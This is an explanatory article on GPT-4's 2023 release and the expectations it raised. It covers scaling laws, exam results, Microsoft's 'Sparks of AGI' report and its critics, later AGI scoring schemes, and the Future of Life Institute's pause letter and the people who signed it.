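# GPT-4 in 2023 and the Expectation of Rapid Successors

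## What was GPT-4, and why did it raise expectations?

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released on 14 March 2023. It takes in text and images and produces text. Fortune (2023) reported that day that GPT-4 had scored among the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored among the bottom 10%. ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced GPT-3.5 to the public, had come out less than four months earlier.

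Within weeks of GPT-4's release, researchers at Microsoft wrote that they saw "sparks" of general intelligence in it, and an open letter asked AI companies to pause training stronger models for six months. Much of this reaction depended on beliefs about what would come next and how soon, which came partly from how companies build these models.

### How companies train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs text through the network. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the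 result is a base model.

Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, where lower is better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

A base model only continues text. At GPT-4's launch, OpenAI noted that the base model needs carefully written prompts just to get it to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked different replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to estimate which replies people would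 prefer. Those estimates served as the score in a further round of training for the chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

OpenAI attributed GPT-4's abilities mostly to pretraining. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training made more difference on TruthfulQA, a test full of tempting false answers, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but the post-trained model was much better. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, when the first reasoning models changed the balance. So in early 2023, how good the next model would be seemed to depend mostly on how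 much larger its pretraining run would be.

### Why researchers expected more compute to give better models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a training run. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen as the text passes forward through the network, and the other four go into working out the adjustments. GPT-3, the model two steps before GPT-4, makes a good worked example because its developers published the figures. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, which gives

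$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

OpenAI had a specific reason to build a model of that size. A few months before, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained a wide range of models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grew. For compute $C$, spent in the best way, the relation was roughly

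$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

The exponent is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. If the loss started at 2.0, the hundredfold increase would lower it to about 1.6 and raise the typical probability assigned to the correct next token from 14% to 20%.

That may seem a small improvement for a hundredfold increase in cost, and few people would have expected a bar exam pass on this evidence alone. But small reductions in loss seemed to bring large gains in usefulness. GPT-3, which had ten times the parameters of any earlier model of its kind, could do things its developers had not trained it for separately. It could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it answered 64% of questions correctly with no examples and 71% with several, which matched the best systems that other researchers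 had tuned for that test.

GPT-4 strengthened the case because OpenAI had forecast part of the result. Its engineers trained small models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, fitted a curve of the form $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$ (where $c$ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used), and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss. They made this prediction shortly after the main training run began, and it was accurate. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

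These predictions had known limits. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves written that the curve must eventually flatten, and a later textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), presents such laws as local fits whose slope can differ between training regimes. The more serious problem for forecasters was that the curve predicts loss, which few people care about for its own sake. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a reasoning task from a competition to find tasks on which larger models did worse. GPT-4 reversed that trend. In March 2023 one could be fairly confident that a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have a lower loss, but there was no formula for working out from that loss what the model could do.

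### What the exams showed

The scores that people quoted in 2023 came from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on exams written for humans, using public materials and purchased practice papers, and estimated the percentile each score would have earned. It did not train the models specifically for the exams. Because the model had seen a minority of the questions during training, OpenAI also ran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

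| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213/400 (about 10th percentile) | 298/400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 154 (about 63rd) | 169 (about 99th) |
| USABO semifinal (biology olympiad) | 43/150 (31st–33rd) | 87/150 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
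| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36/150 (10th–19th) | 30/150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 260 (below 5th) | rating 392 (below 5th) |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

News reports focused on the upper rows of the table. The lower rows show little or no improvement on literary essays and on contest problems that take many steps of original reasoning. GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems, far fewer than a reader would have expected after taking the bar exam result as a measure of general ability. The improvement in ordinary use was also more modest than one might infer from the exam scores. In an OpenAI test, human raters compared pairs of answers to real users' prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and they preferred GPT-4's answer 70% of the time. OpenAI wrote that the difference could be "subtle" in casual conversation,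 and that GPT-4 still made up facts and committed reasoning errors.

In the technical report, OpenAI disclosed much less about how it had obtained these results. Citing competition and safety, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, and how it built the dataset. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates GPT-4's training compute at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations and labels the figure low-precision. If that is right, GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Epoch AI says OpenAI has tended to increase compute around 100 times with each whole number in the series, and this estimate is in keeping with that pattern.

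We think this secrecy had a side effect on forecasting.

Without figures for the size of GPT-4's training run, most people could judge the pace of progress only by test scores and release dates, and the dates were misleading.

### The gap between training and release

| Model | Training finished | Public debut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | by May 2020 | May 2020 (paper) |
| GPT-3.5 | early 2022 | 30 November 2022 (in ChatGPT) |
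| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 |

Only 104 days separate the last two dates in the right-hand column. To someone who first tried a chatbot in December 2022, AI seemed to go from failing the bar exam to passing it comfortably in a little over three months. But GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. OpenAI had spent two years rebuilding its training systems and described GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of them.

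The two releases came so close together largely because of a business decision. According to a February 2023 New York Times article, reprinted in the Khaleej Times, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022 its executives, some of whom worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, told staff to release one built on the older model within two weeks. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later and had more than 30 million users within two months. The article also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worried that the excitement would inflate expectations for future releases.

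OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release, dates the end of GPT-4's training to "August of 2022". This most likely refers to pretraining, since OpenAI kept adjusting the model's behaviour until shortly before launch. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave an account that fits this date. In his essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, he recalled challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to build a model that could pass an advanced high school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years, but in September 2022 he watched OpenAI's model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly.

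GPT-4's base model was about seven months old when the public first saw it in March 2023. OpenAI could have been working on the next model since the previous summer, so a successor might arrive sooner than a count from March 2023 would suggest. But at least 27 months had passed between the end of GPT-3's training and the end of GPT-4's in August 2022. Another 27 months would lead to November 2024, and seven more months of testing would put the release in the middle of 2025.

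Hardware limits were another reason to expect a long wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A training run 100 times as large on the same chips would take about 26 years. Even with the next generation of chips, each about three times as fast, it would need some 800,000 chips running for months.

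ChatGPT had increased the money and effort going into the field, so past intervals between models were an unreliable guide to future ones. Microsoft had agreed a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and Google had declared a "code red" and was speeding up work on its own products. OpenAI had worried about this kind of race before it released GPT-4. It recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate how the launch might speed up AI development, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the effect. OpenAI said the risk of acceleration was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch.

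Epoch AI later noted that many people had expected a model named GPT-5 as early as November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. Others made forecasts about general intelligence or catastrophe, often without giving a date.

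## What was the claim of "sparks" of general intelligence based on?

In March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, fourteen Microsoft researchers published a report of about 150 pages called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*. The lead author was Sébastien Bubeck, who ran a machine learning theory group at the company. The report said that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system. The evidence was a long series of informal experiments on a model that the public could not yet use.

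The experiments began in the autumn of 2022, according to This American Life's radio programme *Greetings, People Of Earth*, for which several of the researchers gave interviews. After a demonstration in September, a limited number of Microsoft staff got access under non-disclosure agreements, and a small group met every Friday to compare findings. Their version handled only text and differed somewhat from the one OpenAI released after further adjustments.

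Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and had just built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, so the authors had reason to favor it. But some of them were skeptical at first. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, had worried about how much Microsoft was spending on such systems. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, thought that language models only appeared to understand, but he changed his mind after long mathematical conversations with GPT-4. Lee still would not say that the model truly understood anything.

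### How the researchers tested GPT-4

The team took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists. The definition covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complicated ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. It doesn't specify how much of each ability a system needs, and Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?* called it vague.

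Machine learning researchers normally test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In an interview that month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said his team wanted a different approach because they did not know exactly what text OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and it might have included the benchmark questions. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests led by Google, contains a hidden code that lets people check whether its questions have leaked into a model's training text, and GPT-4 could reproduce that code.

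Bubeck also distrusted tests written for people. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a website's mock Amazon interview for software engineers. But interviewers assume that a candidate will remember their work from one day to the next, and GPT-4 retained nothing between sessions.

The team therefore made up tasks that they thought could not be on the internet, and often asked follow-up questions. This gave them a better chance of seeing something other than recall. The drawback is that many of their results are single conversations, with no success rate over repeated tries.

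"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes a task in which the models were asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. ChatGPT, running an older model, proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and then stacking the laptop, the bottle and the nail on top, in that order.

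The best-known example in the report came from Bubeck asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. The drawing was crude, with an oval for the body, rectangles for legs and a small yellow triangle for the horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorised it. So the team deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn to the altered code. GPT-4 put the horn on the head, which is better evidence than the original drawing because the model presumably had to work out from the code which shape was the head.

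Lee tried a puzzle about what people believe. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would expect to find the cat in the basket, and added that the box and the basket "think nothing since they are not sentient". This is weaker evidence than the unicorn's horn, because psychologists have used puzzles of this form for decades. Eisenstein noted in *A test of artificial intelligence*, a feature in *Nature*, that well-established psychological tests are probably in the training text.

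### What the authors claimed and what others added

The report makes the modest claim that GPT-4, along with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, showed more general intelligence than earlier AI systems. Even critics mostly accepted that one model could now write code, discuss law and compose verse. The trend had begun before GPT-4. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) reports that the psychologist Taylor Webb was shocked in early 2022 by how many abstract, IQ-style problems GPT-3 could solve.

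"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also called GPT-4 an early form of AGI, which was more contentious. Bubeck accepted his interviewer's term "lowercase" AGI for what he meant, which was that GPT-4 could discuss nearly any subject, reason about it and use tools. He thought it would qualify as capitalised AGI if it also had memory and could learn new concepts. He did not think general intelligence required coping with every possible environment, since humans cannot do so either. Many readers had a more demanding idea of AGI, so the dispute was partly about what the term meant.

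"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" did not forecast that much stronger systems would soon follow. It raised the possibility that further progress would need a new approach, beyond predicting the next word. Bubeck told an interviewer that it was "not clear whether the acceleration is going to keep going". But Microsoft introduced the interview by calling the new models "a signal of accelerating progress to come", and the pause letter cited the paper among its evidence.

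The report understandably led readers to expect rapid progress. Bubeck said that as a doctoral student he had expected computers to master Go by about 2020 and language about twenty years later. He thought both had happened by the end of the 2010s. He worried about where this faster progress would lead, but he gave no date for AGI.

### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the AGI claim "silly" within days. He asked whether a calculator might also count as an early yet incomplete version of AGI. The comparison is fair, because the phrase sets no threshold that a system could fail to meet. His larger complaint was about secrecy. Outsiders could not test the paper's central claim, that GPT-4 could reason and deduce, without knowing what was in the training data. OpenAI had also begun adding users' experiments to that data,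 so even new test questions might soon be part of it.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible, because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. Bubeck dealt with the unknown training data by using newly invented tasks, whose answers GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised. This is a reasonable response to the memorisation problem, but it doesn't make the experiments reproducible, which only OpenAI could have done.

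Critics also objected that the paper relied too heavily on chosen examples. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, quoted in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), thought that the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims". Bubeck regarded the unicorn test as "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening". One success on a really new task can show that a model is able to do it, but reveals little about how reliably. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University was reluctant to speak of understanding when a system does the right thing 80% of the time and something bizarre the other 20%. Relying on chosen failures has the same defect. In August 2023 the AI researcher Konstantine Arkoudas declared GPT-4 "utterly incapable of reasoning" on the basis of 21 problems.

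*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offered a more useful criticism because it made predictions. The paper argued that tests designed for humans reveal the abilities that models share with humans but miss the weaknesses peculiar to models. To find those weaknesses, McCoy, Yao and colleagues started from what developers train a model to do, mainly predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that a model should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

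They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found this pattern repeatedly. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or likely case | Accuracy, rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
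| Encoding text in a simple cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula of no special importance, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues used a date-stamped public version of GPT-4 and posted their code and test items so other researchers could check the work. They deliberately picked tasks on which they expected trouble, so the gap between the columns matters more than the percentages themselves, which are a poor guide to GPT-4's overall ability. The results make it risky to infer from a good answer that a model has a general method for that kind of problem. They do not refute the claim that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models, and McCoy and colleagues allowed that a system might show both "sparks" and "embers".

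Bubeck's later position was closer to this than his earlier remarks suggest. In March 2025 Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, debated Emily Bender, a linguist who had helped coin the term "stochastic parrot" for language models. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he described the models as both parrot and spark, and said the balance was shifting. He still held that one can judge understanding only by probing a system in conversation. Bender replied that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden.

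### Scoring GPT-4 against a definition of AGI

The Microsoft team had a definition of intelligence but no scale for measuring it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Marcus was a co-author.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. The paper scores ten broad domains, each worth 10 points, and divides them into narrower abilities with their own points. General knowledge, for example, consists of five subjects worth 2 points each. The paper adapts its tests of these abilities from the ones psychologists use on people, and a total score of 100% would mean AGI.

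| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

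GPT-4's zero for reasoning about new problems is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's "undeniable evidence". But McCoy and colleagues' objection to human tests also applies to this scale. The total also combines different kinds of progress. Of the 30 points separating the two models, 13 come from mathematics and reasoning, and 10 from sight and hearing.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticised the adding up. In an ordinary average, excellent general knowledge can make up for having no long-term memory at all, whereas in a person a severe deficit in one faculty tends to hold back the others. Fourati used a family of averages instead. For ten domain scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$, each as a percentage of the maximum,

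$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores lower the result more. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the scores), and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. Fourati averaged $M_p$ over $p$ from −1 to 1 and got 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

The geometric mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on how zeros are treated. A single zero would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Using one thousandth instead would roughly double that score for the same model. On both scales, GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 and its abilities were uneven. Neither percentage measures how far away AGI is, so neither can be combined with a rate of progress to estimate when it will arrive.

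Other researchers rejected the idea of a single score. In the Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does and proposed judging it by successive tiers of evidence, much as people judge one another. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, the most capable language models already met the standards for adequate conversation and expert performance, which includes olympiad gold medals. The remaining tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers increasingly train systems for the tests, and that performance drops in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests.

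### What became of the weaknesses

The Microsoft researchers acknowledged GPT-4's limits and devoted a section of their report to its poor planning. Bubeck's favourite example was an arithmetic equation in which GPT-4 had to change one digit so that the result changed in a specified way. A person would try the digits in turn, but GPT-4 immediately named one that didn't work, then made further mistakes trying to justify it. Bubeck attributed both faults to the way the model writes one word after another, without being able to go back.

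The team had partly remedied this by telling GPT-4 to write out every intermediate step, which raised its accuracy on sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 to 90% for numbers up to 200, and to 100% for numbers up to 40. OpenAI later trained o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, to work this way routinely. The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1 broke problems down systematically, earned near-perfect scores on a Dutch school mathematics exam, and kept its reasoning coherent over long planning tasks. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning, a domain that includes planning, suggest that developers had largely but not entirely overcome the weakness by 2025.

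Bubeck had broadly anticipated this solution. In March 2023 he said that next-word prediction might be good enough for training, but that a model would need a "slightly different system" when generating answers, to plan and revisit its mistakes. McCoy and colleagues repeated their experiments on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The model did substantially better than earlier ones on many of the tests, but it still did better when the answer was likely than when it was unlikely.

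Hallucination, the confident invention of facts, proved harder to fix. GPT-4 had given the Microsoft team the wrong gate for a McDonald's at the Seattle airport, C2 instead of B3. Bubeck thought that hallucinations in summaries could soon be "fully solved" by having a second copy of the model check the summary against the original. He knew of no remedy for hallucinations about the world at large. Hendrycks and colleagues count avoiding hallucination as part of memory retrieval, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 4 out of 10.

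Bubeck thought GPT-4 lacked two things it needed to be full AGI, memory and learning. A user who taught GPT-4 to work with new software had to explain it again the next day. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new information from experience. So in 2025 GPT-5 still had what Bubeck had considered GPT-4's main shortcoming, despite large gains in mathematics and reasoning.

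The clearest limit Bubeck named was that GPT-4 could not prove mathematical theorems that humans did not know how to prove. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that later systems would. On 5 December 2024, he and McCoy debated a version of this question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. According to the institute's *Debate* (2024), the motion was that the current way of scaling up language models was sufficient to generate the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures. Bubeck spoke for it and McCoy against. In *Understanding the abilities of AI systems* (2024), a talk at the same workshop, McCoy argued that one must compare a model's abilities with its training data to see whether they go beyond it.

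AI systems passed Bubeck's test in 2026. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to even approximately solve certain computational problems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that autumn in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). He also said in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that every time he gave his lecture on AI and mathematics, he had to add the big theorems that AI had proved since the last time. The new systems most likely owe much to the reasoning training that began with o1. Bubeck was right that AI would reach major conjectures, but AI developed for two more years between the debate and these proofs, so the proofs do not show that the methods of December 2024 were sufficient.

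In 2023 Bubeck had also wondered what it would mean if an AI produced a correct proof that no human could follow. Experts could follow the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but it took effort. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks doing almost nothing but studying the proof. She studied it with a group that included Subhash Khot, after whom the conjecture is sometimes named.

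## What did the pause letter say, and what did it predict?

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. It asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to reduce extreme risks from new technologies. More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, and the institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

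Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting several outsiders, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The other signers saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign it, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which answers questions and criticism.

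The best-known signer was Elon Musk, who had cofounded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. His foundation was a major donor to the institute, but the institute's leader, the physicist Max Tegmark, said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions fake signatures on the early list from Xi Jinping and from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the pause. Communications of the ACM noted that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign.

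### The argument, step by step

The letter starts from the premise that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Its footnote for this claim cites the Microsoft researchers' "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's technical report, so the evidence was chosen examples and exam scores. The institute did not define "general tasks", and "becoming" is vague enough to fit almost any level of ability.

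The institute then asked four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehood? Should they automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? A reader could answer no to all four without thinking that any of these things was close. Part of the institute's point was that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such choices.

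The letter then put the burden of proof on developers, saying they should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the stronger the grounds for that confidence had to be. The institute quoted a recent OpenAI statement about AGI, which said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. The institute responded, "We agree. That point is now."

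Quoting OpenAI was an effective way to put pressure on the company, but the letter's request went further than the sentence it quoted. OpenAI had described limiting the rate of growth in compute, which would still allow growth. If developers had agreed to increase compute only tenfold with each new model, instead of OpenAI's usual hundredfold, they would have done what OpenAI described and still broken the pause.

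The letter asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". It said governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter did not define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The institute's FAQ suggested applying the pause to models above a threshold of training compute. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so another company could not have known for certain whether its next model would use more. A workable rule would have required OpenAI to disclose the figure or someone to choose a threshold.

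During the pause, AI companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted governments to create AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. It cited the precedents of human cloning and other technologies that society had restricted.

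Work on existing models and most AI research could continue under the proposed pause. Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research.

### Did the letter contain a forecast?

The letter gives no date for AGI or for any disaster. The only length of time it mentions is the six-month pause. The main text mentions AGI only when referring to OpenAI's statement about it. Most sentences about danger use words such as "can", "could" and "might".

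In a firmer sentence, the institute wanted well-funded institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". This is a prediction, but it has no deadline and no measure of "dramatic", so it is hard to see what evidence could prove it wrong.

The institute's FAQ came closer to a timeline. In it, the institute defined AGI as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task" and said it was working on the assumption that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". It acknowledged that this might be wrong and that the FAQ did not necessarily reflect the signers' views. This prediction can't be scored either, because it is unclear whose expectations the institute had in mind.

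### What the request took for granted

The request still depended on beliefs about how fast AI would advance. The three expectations below are inferred from the letter's argument, and the institute did not offer them as dated forecasts.

The letter assumed, among other things, that developers were already training stronger systems or soon would be, since an immediate pause would otherwise have had nothing to stop. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted an early draft that asked for the pause to include "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI told Wired that it was not training GPT-5, and the final version of the letter left those words out. Altman said in April that the company would not be training GPT-5 "for some time". This weakened the case for urgency, though another developer could still have been training a stronger model.

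The request also depended on six months being long enough for useful preparation, and on the leading developers being more than six months ahead of anyone who kept going. The institute conceded in the FAQ that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would help build the political will for it. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

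A six-month pause also raises the question of when to start it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes an alternative called the surgical pause, in which developers would wait to pause until just before they would build something dangerous. The rationale is that safety researchers learn more when they have more advanced models to experiment on.

Finally, the letter described systems that no one, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control. This was slightly too strong a claim about GPT-4, since OpenAI had forecast its loss well. The argument for a pause depended on important abilities of the next models remaining unpredictable. If developers could forecast a model's abilities in some detail, independent experts could review each training run in advance and allow the safe ones to go ahead.

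| Derived expectation | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Developers were training stronger systems, or soon would be | At least one developer was training a model more capable than GPT-4 between late March and late September 2023 | No developer was doing so in that period |
| Six months was long enough to matter | A six-month delay would have put useful safeguards in place before stronger models arrived, without letting rivals catch up | The safeguards needed years of work, or rivals were less than six months behind |
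| Developers could not predict what they would build | Developers kept discovering important abilities or behaviours only during or after training | Developers made specific forecasts of new models' abilities before training, and these were mostly accurate |

The expectation about stronger systems is the easiest to check. A better model released by September 2023 would confirm it, but a company may hold a finished model for months, so the lack of a release would not disprove it. The expectation about six months is the hardest to check because developers did not carry out the pause. One can only look at how quickly safeguards and rival models developed without it.

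### What the signers believed

The pause letter drew thousands of signatures, but Struckman and Kupiec (2023) found in *Why They're Worried* that signing it did not necessarily mean believing dangerous AI was near. The two MIT students sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers with public addresses and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They received contributions from 37 people and interviewed 21.

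Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed expected one. A large majority also did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons.

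They signed anyway to influence others. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give "some cover to companies for being cautious". The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators because he thought they could make a difference and a thousand signatures could not. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Everyone in the study thought AI development was moving too fast, but their worries were mostly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. An exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who thought it unsafe to build anything more powerful than GPT-4 because even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

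Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their study had a very small sample and obvious selection bias. About a quarter of the people they emailed took part, and early signers whom the institute had approached personally may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. The study also provides little information about timelines. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether AGI was likely "within a lifetime", so people who expected it in 2027 and people who expected it in 2070 could both have answered 5.

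Other signers' public statements fit the same pattern. Peter Stone of the University of Texas told Wired that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He objected that people had barely had time to explore what ChatGPT could do before OpenAI upgraded it with GPT-4. This is a reasonable concern about releases, but a pause in training would have addressed it only indirectly, because companies could still have released models they had already trained. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University withdrew his name a day after signing, as researchers argued about what to demand.

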